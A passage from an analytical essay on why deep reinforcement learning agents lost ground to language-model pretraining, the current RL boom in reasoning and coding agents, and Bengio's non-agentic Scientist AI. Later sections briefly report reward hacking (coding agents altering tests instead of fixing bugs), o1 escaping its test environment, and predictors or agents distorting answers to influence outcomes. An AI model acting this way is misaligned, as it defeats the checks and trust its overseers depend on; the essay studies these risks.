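If k is 0.9, the required lead is ten times as large. In the small-gap example it rises from 4 to 40, so a lead of 30 is no longer enough, because agents would be worth 34.5 points to the laboratory and pretraining 35. Transfer can therefore prevent lock-in even when the gap is small and the returns are strong.

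This explanation has the best direct evidence, because the laboratories' computers, researchers and even PPO did move to language models. It also makes the checkable prediction that organisations with assets suited to only one approach should have been slower to switch than OpenAI, even when they held the same beliefs about which approach was better. Zaremba's remark about a robotics company fits this prediction, but the company was hypothetical.

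Seven years may also have been too short for lock-in. In the model, the number of adoptions matters more than the number of years. From a level start, a random walk with limits at 5 and −5 takes 25 adoptions on average to reach one of them. With the large gap and limits at 101 and −5, it takes 505. Only a handful of laboratories ran large agent projects before 2020. QWERTY took about two decades to go from Remington's factory to dominance, and it needed a large population of trained typists. The agents had no comparable group of users.

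If lack of time prevented lock-in, switching should have become harder as investment grew. DeepMind had spent more on agents than OpenAI had and switched later, as expected. But two laboratories are a very small sample, and Hassabis's low opinion of OpenAI's scaling is enough to explain the delay. Better evidence would be a record of what it cost laboratories to move staff and software in, say, 2016 and 2020.

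Transferable investment and a large quality gap are therefore the best-supported explanations, and both may be correct. Neither contradicts Arthur's model, which implies that a lead will fail under those conditions. To refute the model, someone would have to show that the agents had gained the lead it requires for lock-in and lost anyway. That would take estimates of the gap and the returns made before the outcome was known, and nobody made any in 2016. Without them, the case cannot refute the model, but this is a weakness in the theory, because one can choose values afterwards to fit almost any result.

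The episode gives slightly more support to Liebowitz and Margolis. A laboratory that pays for early experiments can also benefit from the later, larger ones, so it has a reason to adopt a promising method before it yields a return. Scaling laws then gave laboratories some evidence about future returns, which adopters in Arthur's model ignore. OpenAI and DeepMind behaved much more like the forward-looking owners in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument than like typists choosing which keyboard to learn.

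### How much one reversal can prove

A single reversal refutes the claim that investment always decides which approach wins, no matter how people found the example. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that investment usually decides, and its strength depends on why people are discussing this case rather than another.

Suppose "usually" means that the better-funded approach wins 80% of contests. The alternative is that funding makes no difference, so the better-funded approach wins 50%. Someone who begins by thinking the two equally likely picks a contest at random and finds a reversal. The chance of that was 0.2 on the first hypothesis and 0.5 on the second, so their confidence in "usually" should fall from 50% to

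0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 29%

Their confidence should change much less if they look through 20 contests and report that they found a reversal. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%, if the better-funded approach usually wins, and almost exactly 100% if funding makes no difference. Their confidence that the better-funded approach usually wins should fall only from 50% to 49.7%, because they would have expected to find a reversal in either case.

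The agents' defeat falls somewhere between these two examples. People would have written about the largest AI projects of the 2010s whatever happened to them, so the case was not selected only for being an upset. But it serves as a lesson about investment only because the side with more computing power lost. If AlphaGo's successors had become the leading AI systems, few people would have drawn a lesson about funding from their success.

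To learn how often leads fail, one would need a list of the approaches that funders were backing in a given year, with their budgets, drawn up without regard to what happened later. Further examples of famous reversals would only show again that a lead can fail. Liebowitz and Margolis describe one in home video. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977, the American company RCA released its first VHS machines, which could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, because buyers cared more about recording time than about Sony's lead.

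Even such a list would omit approaches that never received enough money to produce a result. Arthur expects that many discarded technologies might have done as well as the winners if they had been developed as much. He cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional engine and cost no more in fuel. David compares undiscovered cases of lock-in to dark stars, which are invisible but affect what we see.

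These missing cases also weaken the argument that harmful lock-in must be rare because few examples have been proven. If nobody developed the losing technology, its performance cannot be compared with the winner's. But the missing cases are not evidence for harmful lock-in either, since many neglected ideas were probably bad.

### Neural networks as an earlier reversal

Neural networks were themselves once neglected. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic, in which programmers wrote down knowledge and rules for a computer to apply. According to Hooker, researchers invented backpropagation, the method of working out how to adjust a network's weights, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with the type of network that later succeeded at recognising images. Deep networks took about three decades to become widely accepted.

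Hooker blames much of the delay on hardware. Ordinary processors handle instructions one after another and move data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which made it impractical to train networks with many layers. Most of the special AI computers that companies and governments built in the 1980s suited logic programs instead. LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages in AI until the mid-1990s, also made rules easy to write and neural networks awkward to write.

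In the 2000s researchers began training networks on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. AlexNet's success in 2012 brought in the money that made DQN and GPT-1 possible.

This is a second case of a poorly supported approach winning, but it is also good evidence for lock-in. A better approach spent decades on the margins, partly because the tools of the time suited its rival. A historian writing in 1995 could reasonably have listed deep networks among the ideas that failed on merit. Without a mass market for video games, they might have stayed on that list much longer. The case isn't a clean test of funding, however, because the effects of the money spent on symbolic AI are hard to separate from the effects of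 lacking suitable chips. By 2012 researchers had also moved from hand-written rules to other kinds of machine learning, so deep networks did not take over directly from symbolic AI.

The two reversals are connected. Pretraining could overtake the agents quickly because the earlier reversal had already produced the chips and software it needed. Pretraining also gave useful results at small scale, so its supporters could show progress before asking for large sums. Neural networks in the 1980s had neither advantage, and their supporters waited decades for hardware that other people would pay for. An approach that works only at great expense, or only on equipment made specially for it, would be in the same position.

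## Does today's reinforcement learning boom repeat the earlier one?

RL came back as a way to improve language models after pretraining. InstructGPT used a small amount of it in 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that the full version solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, solved 12%.

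OpenAI did not publish its method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one that worked about as well, together with the weights of its model, R1.

Developers then extended this training to tools and long software tasks. For a software task, the RL environment might be a copy of a project with a known bug. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code, and it earns a reward if the project's tests pass at the end. In a long task, the model can run out of room for more text. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), an announcement from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a model that then summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. RL trains it to write useful summaries.

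A system like this is an agent in the same sense as OpenAI Five, because it takes many actions before reaching a result. Whether it will also be overtaken depends largely on what RL does to a network that has already learned from trillions of tokens.

### One problem, four answers

RL from verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers, each with its reasoning. Because it picks tokens at random from its probabilities, the answers differ.
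2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code the model wrote, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of the others less likely.

DeepSeek's algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates but drops the second output that predicted the return. The other answers to the same problem provide the comparison instead. The advantage of answer i is

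Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / s

where rᵢ is its reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that 3 or 5 divides. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are both, so the answer is 47. The model writes four answers:

| Final answer | Reasoning | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 33 + 20 | 0 | −0.58 |
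| 47 | 33 + 20 − 6 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 41 | 33 + 20 − 6 − 6 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 53 | 33 + 20 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether or not its step was sound. All four answers contain 33 + 20, so training raises that step's probability once and lowers it three times, and the effects roughly cancel. The net effect is mostly a push towards subtracting 6 exactly once.

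If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per problem. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.0016%. GRPO therefore needs to start from a network that already succeeds occasionally, as a pretrained one does, and not from random weights.

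### R1-Zero and the cheaper way to copy it

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first applied this method to a base model without showing it any worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 77.9% in the version of the paper that *Nature* published later that year. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go, but R1-Zero's base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of data, much of it written by people. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples before starting RL.

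DeepSeek then tried large-scale RL on a smaller base model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0% on the same test. The same base model reached 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples generated largely with R1's help. Training the smaller model on these examples therefore worked much better than repeating R1's RL on it. But the examples were good because of RL on a model with 671 billion parameters, so someone still had to run RL on a large model once.

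This makes a lead in RL hard to keep. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Denain and Wu (2026), cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to copy its abilities. In terms of Arthur's model of lock-in, part of the return on one company's investment goes to its rivals.

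### How much of the budget goes to RL

R1's training after pretraining took a little over 5% as much computing time as pretraining its base model. According to the *Nature* version of the paper, training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the examples used between them took about 147,000 hours of graphics-chip time, compared with 2.66 million hours for pretraining.

A year later, in February 2026, Cursor reported a very different ratio. It said that it had scaled RL 20-fold on the pretrained model behind Composer 1, and that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, so RL alone could have used slightly less than the post-training total. Cursor gave neither amount and did not name the base model, which matters because the ratio is easier to reach with a small one. Its post is still the clearest public statement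 that a commercial agent took more compute after pretraining than during it.

Developers also pay for tasks. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The amount discussed exceeds DeepMind's entire administrative expenses for 2019, roughly $900 million. Anthropic now has thousands of environments, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

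Such figures describe the training of finished models, which is a small part of what companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs, including RL, with total spending on research compute at three companies:

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
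| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments, generating data, and models that the companies never released. If half of OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024 had been for RL, that would have been about 5% of its research compute budget. Nobody outside the company knows how the experiments were split between RL and pretraining. Cursor's ratio therefore doesn't show that RL takes most of the industry's research compute.

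RL's share also depends on whether one counts operations or dollars. Much of the chips' time in RL goes to generating answers, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume that chips do useful work at 15–35% of their top speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, the same number of operations would cost two and a half times as much in RL, so a developer that split its operations evenly would spend about 70% of the money on RL.

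### What RL adds when pretraining stands still

Published figures for OpenAI's models provide something close to a natural experiment. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He set the losses beside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese news report, gives the numbers:

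| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3, o1's successor | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5, a larger model without o1's reasoning training | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but gained only 10 points. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan was arguing against using loss alone to limit AI development, so he had reason to pick cases where loss doesn't reflect progress. But Pachocki concedes the main point in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that reasoning in a chain of thought greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

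The timing across companies fits too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled when its reasoning models arrived in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that each company got a one-time boost when it scaled up RL. Others attribute Anthropic's boost to coding agents that help with its research, and the dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

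### New abilities or steadier ones?

A higher score could mean that RL taught the model something, or that the model now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

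1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is how the ranking can reverse, with invented probabilities for two problems:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, one attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Harder problem, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 16% | 47.5% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The team concluded that RL made models more likely to take reasoning paths they could already find, and less likely to take some others.

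The base models could have reached some correct AIME answers by luck. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The team read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions among the base models' attempts. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the code results, because a program has to pass tests.

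Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the gain matters a great deal in practice. Reading 256 answers to find the good one is impractical, and an agent's small failures add up. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, which looks like a new ability to an observer.

Others replied that Yue and colleagues had studied models with too little RL. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used RL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The improvement was largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, RL brought little or no improvement when the model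 was allowed many attempts. The starting model had also been trained on R1's outputs, so this was not a test of RL on a plain base model. *ProRL* shows that long training can extend what a small model can do, at least on kinds of puzzle that were rare in its earlier training.

Khatri and colleagues (2025) asked how far more compute would take RL. Their study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

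R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

R is the share of test problems the model solves after RL training with compute C, R₀ is the share it solves before RL, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A, 10,000 chip-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, the model solves 40% of problems after 10,000 chip-hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million.

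The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run of ScaleRL, their best recipe, and predicted the second half well. This gives developers of RL-trained models some of the ability to forecast results that scaling laws gave to pretraining, and that the Dota team never had. But the curve also levels off at a ceiling. Most changes to the recipe only altered how quickly training approached that ceiling, though a few raised it. Using a larger pretrained model raised it a lot, and the larger model passed the smaller one's result with a sixth of the RL compute.

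### Ord's case against RL, and Epoch AI's answer

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that rewards give today's agents even less information than they gave the earlier game players. Late in pretraining, each token carries perhaps 3 bits of new information. A reasoning problem of the o1 period took over 10,000 tokens to yield at most one bit, and a software task that takes a person an hour or two may need a million tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

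R1-Zero shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. It trained for about 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million answers in total. Judging an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, so the whole run provided at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose fivefold. So little information could hardly have taught mathematics from scratch, but it could have taught a network that already knew a lot of mathematics which of its habits to rely on. This is close to Yue and colleagues' interpretation.

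Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits, and that one bit about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web comment. He worries most about breadth, because he expects RL to improve mostly what developers train for, while pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects their developers had not thought about. He cites the Atari agents, for which practice at one game usually made it harder to learn another.

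In a separate essay, Ord estimated the returns to RL from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute when answering questions raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the score rose about half as steeply with RL compute, he reckoned that matching the 20%-to-80% gain would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much RL.

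Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to infer from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. It adds that ScaleRL's line was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at much smaller scales. In Ord's calculation, doubling the slope cuts the required increase in compute from 10,000 times to 100 times. Epoch AI agrees with him that RL helps largely by letting models use longer answers, which cost more to produce, but estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, a model in April 2025 needed 43 million tokens to reach 27%, and one in December needed 5 million. Ord's argument about information still holds, but his figure of 10,000 is too uncertain to support a forecast.

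### Pretraining speeds up again

Ord wrote in October 2025 that there had been little progress in scaling pretraining since GPT-4. OpenAI's loss figures support this for that period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes how little the figures differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from post-training.

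Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as the previous rate of 0.022 a year. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. In his view, pretraining creates abilities and RL is one of several ways to draw them out. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly argues that pretraining supplies knowledge and RL gives the model access to it.

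The curve should be read with caution, because Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement and OpenAI's test set is small. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the apparent exhaustion of pretraining in 2025 was one company's engineering trouble, and anyone who moved money to RL because they thought pretraining was finished had misread the evidence.

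Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) provide more direct evidence in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without writing down steps, whereas RL can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Pretraining thus still improves a kind of reasoning that RL on long written answers does not obviously supply.

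Cursor's later models support the same conclusion. The company had spent more compute after pretraining than during it, but it then went back to improving the model that RL starts from. For its next model, Composer 2, it did further pretraining on code before applying RL. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of the RL that followed. By the time of Composer 2.5, Cursor was also training a much larger model of its own with ten times the total compute.

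### The two booms side by side

| | 2013–2020 | Since late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Usually random weights, sometimes imitation of human games | A pretrained language model |
| Tasks | One game or one robot skill per network | Mathematics, code and tool use in the same network |
| Source of reward | Scores, wins, and points that engineers chose by hand | Answer checkers, software tests and ratings |
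| Supply of practice | A fast simulator, often with self-play | Thousands of environments, which people have to write or buy |
| Revenue | Payments from a parent company, gifts and investment | Subscriptions and fees for use |

The most important difference is that today's agents all start from a pretrained network, as OpenAI's Minecraft agents needed to. Pretraining replaced the earlier agents in 2020, but pretraining and RL are now stages of one product. A laboratory that finds pretraining more rewarding can shift compute towards it and still apply RL to the result.

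Environments for agents to practise in are harder to supply now than in the earlier boom. A computer can simulate Go with almost no human labour, but a realistic office task needs a working copy of the software, a starting situation and a check that catches wrong answers, so environments now cost enough for newspapers to report the spending.

### Customers for agents

Today's agents earn money from outside customers. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding agent Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release.

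OpenAI's staff rely on agents for research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power for three months to keep their agents.

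OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, because the company sells these agents and does not pay list prices for them. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved, which would distort the success rates. Outside use is lower but growing. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of active users at other organisations who used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that business users' weekly requests to its large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while their total requests grew 1.4-fold. Not all of these requests involve agents, but people are choosing the models in which RL plays the largest part.

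Google's difficulties in 2026 are better evidence of demand, because they show how lacking a good agent hurts a company. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its promised June release and a later date in July, and was still unreleased in August. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding. One said Google had concentrated on protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals pulled ahead with agents. The engineers were anonymous and some were plainly unhappy with their employer, but Google's spokesperson acknowledged that its models needed to improve at coding and agentic work.

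No company lost ground in 2019 for being late with a StarCraft agent. Google's case also counts against the idea that investment decides such contests. It had its own chips, enormous revenue and the laboratory that had built AlphaGo and AlphaStar, but it still fell behind in agents because it had put its effort elsewhere. The lag need not last. Google had begun training Gemini 4 by August, and by December that model was among the strongest available to the public.

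### What could go wrong again

Of the earlier boom's failures, narrow skills are the most likely to return. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) summarises mixed findings on this. One group found that RL on mathematics carries over to other subjects better than fine-tuning on examples does, while another found that the benefits are uneven and that rarer tasks need their own training data. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Because these agents are pretrained, unlike the Atari agents, they would probably not fail completely on an unfamiliar task. But given how many levels of a single game the Procgen agents needed, even thousands of environments may be too small a sample of office work.

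Badly designed rewards are causing problems again. In the earlier boom, an agent playing a boat-racing game collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. Today, a coding agent may alter the tests instead of fixing the bug. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents with its models. The consequences are more serious than in a boat-racing game because these agents act on computers that people depend on.

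Success on tasks that a program can score may also be a poor guide to success on other tasks, as it was for the game-playing agents. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them. He finds that the tasks OpenAI's agents can finish in real work are much shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. This problem is much milder than in 2019, when the game-playing agents did no useful work at all, but it could disappoint investors who have invested based on those forecasts.

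Some of the spending could be hard to recover. An environment that imitates one company's accounting software is about as specialised as Dota's reward for gold. It would lose much of its value if better pretrained models could learn such software from its manual. Developers cannot yet easily avoid the expense by having agents write the environments. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of the tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluation.

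## What does the episode imply for AI designed not to be an agent?

Flawed rewards become more dangerous as agents become more capable, and some researchers would rather build powerful AI that has no goals. The most detailed proposal is the Scientist AI, which the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and twelve colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The Scientist AI would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, and people or other software would decide what to do.

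Pretraining is a hopeful precedent for AI designed not to be an agent, because it also involves no goals and it overtook deep reinforcement learning agents after starting with little investment. But developers then turned the pretrained models into agents.

### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Neither part commits itself to a single theory. The probability of an answer is an average over all of them:

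P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose some tomato plants have wilted, and a gardener asks whether they will recover by tomorrow if watered. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Probability, given the evidence | Chance of recovery | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry soil | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Fungus | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Damaged roots | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

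The answer is the sum of the last column, 59%. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would give 90%. Real questions have too many possible theories to list, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, because their training objective has only one best solution. They contrast this with evidence that current AI systems become more prone to deception as they grow.

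A base language model would instead predict what somebody would write about wilted tomatoes. Bengio set up LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build the Scientist AI, which also learns from text. Its training, however, separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The system would look for an explanation of a forum post recommending fungicide, which might be that the writer sells fungicide.

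Bengio and colleagues distinguish three components of agency. The design keeps intelligence, restricts the range of actions to giving answers, and removes goal-directedness. It also carries no memory from one question to the next, which makes long-running plans harder.

A system that only makes predictions can still learn to influence events. For example, a bank might have a 10% chance of a run if nobody expects one, but a 95% chance if a forecaster whom everyone follows announces that a run is likely. Forecasts of 10% and 95% would both be accurate, but the 95% forecast leaves less uncertainty about the outcome. Its average negative-logarithm score, where lower is better, is 0.20, against 0.33 for the 10% forecast. Training that compared published forecasts with later events would therefore favour the forecast that makes a run likely.

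LawZero never rewards its system during training for the effects of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. In the bank example, the answer is then 10%.

In July 2026 a team led by Bengio published a mathematical argument that this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which the training does not encourage. If harm took ten false answers, and each had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all ten would be 10^−20. However, a hidden goal would make the false answers tend to occur together, so they would no longer be independent. The argument excludes such goals only under its stated assumptions, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test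 those assumptions. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

### LawZero's budget

LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million and 15 staff. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025), until around the end of 2026. By August 2025 the total had passed $35 million (Hemmadi, 2025). That figure excludes the computing resources Nvidia donated in July 2026, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026).

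LawZero had raised $35 million by August 2025, enough to cover about two and a half days of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing, which totaled $5 billion. Developing a leading model now costs several billion dollars, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), and only five companies have been able to spend that much. Even a $2 billion model would cost 57 times what LawZero had raised. For comparison, OpenAI's Dota agent used 35 times as much training compute as GPT-2.

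### Why neglect might hide a good design

Low spending on an approach is poor evidence against it if the low spending has another explanation. Pretraining received little money in 2018 because few people had seen what it could do. Low spending on non-agentic AI also has a commercial explanation. If a predictor prevents a disaster, everyone benefits but the company that built it collects only a small part of the value, whereas an agent that fixes software earns its developer money straight away.

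The Scientist AI also has an advantage that neural networks lacked in the 1980s, because it can use existing chips and existing text.

The precedent is less close on results. GPT-1 produced good results on a small budget, while LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical argument about safety, which doesn't show how well the system predicts. LawZero could afford an experiment like GPT-1 many times over, since its $35 million is nearly three times the highest estimate of what GPT-3's training run cost. If a small Scientist AI gave more accurate probabilities than an ordinary language model of the same size, it would be in much the same position as GPT-1 in 2018. Without a result like that, the history shows only that a neglected design can be good.

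### Why developers turn predictors into agents

Pretraining became the general-purpose resource that agents had lacked rather than an alternative to them, and within a few years developers were selling coding agents built on it. The Scientist AI's designers want to rule out agents, which have been the most profitable use of pretraining, so pretraining's commercial success is a doubtful guide to whether their system would succeed commercially.

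Bengio and colleagues' system could be converted into an agent in the same way. They acknowledge that a user could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. They would rely on technical guardrails, security and law to stop people from doing this dangerously. LawZero itself is now researching agentic extensions of its predictor.

Gwern expects people to turn any useful predictor into an agent, because they want results rather than predictions. A driver who asks for the best route wants to arrive, and would rather not drive at all. Chess shows how the human's part can shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the players left most moves to the program, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly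 decided games.

Buyers seem to agree with Gwern, given how fast revenue from coding agents has grown. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because users want them, and that AI systems trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents anyway. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

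Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from and how much computation to spend on it. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which an alloy melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each test shows only whether a sample melted at one temperature. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range narrows it to about one degree in ten tests, since 1,000 / 2^10 ≈ 1. If it instead received results at random temperatures, it would need about 2,000 tests to narrow the range that far on average. The advantage is usually smaller. Gwern cites experimental designs that beat an even division of trials by 50% or more.

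But a system does not need goals to choose good experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities are enough. For the alloy, a predictor can estimate the chance of melting at each temperature, and a few lines of ordinary code can pick the temperature where the estimate is closest to 50%. A test there gives the most information, so this rule produces the same ten-step search. LawZero's design likewise leaves searches and tool use to separate code that people can audit.

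Gwern also uses "action" much more broadly than Bengio does. One of Gwern's examples is attention, which lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. GPT-3 learned to use attention from prediction alone, so a system that is not goal-directed in Bengio's sense can have some of the benefits that Gwern attributes to agency.

The two sides still disagree about long tasks. A simple rule that picks the most informative next step may do badly when the value of a step depends on a hundred later ones. RL can learn which early steps lead to success. It raised o3's capability score far above GPT-4o's, but nobody has measured how much of that gain a predictor with fixed rules could match.

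Gwern's proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool also has a gap. An agent that just answers questions can replace a predictor only if its answers are equally honest. An agent whose reward depends on what people do next has an incentive to distort its answers, and a buyer may not be able to detect the distortion.

### Where prediction is the product

An honest probability estimate is most useful when someone else is about to act on it. LawZero wants to sell the Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action is harmful and block the action if that chance exceeded some threshold. The spread of agents would then create demand for a system that is not an agent. Because the guardrail is software, it would also avoid much of the delay that Gwern expects from human supervision.

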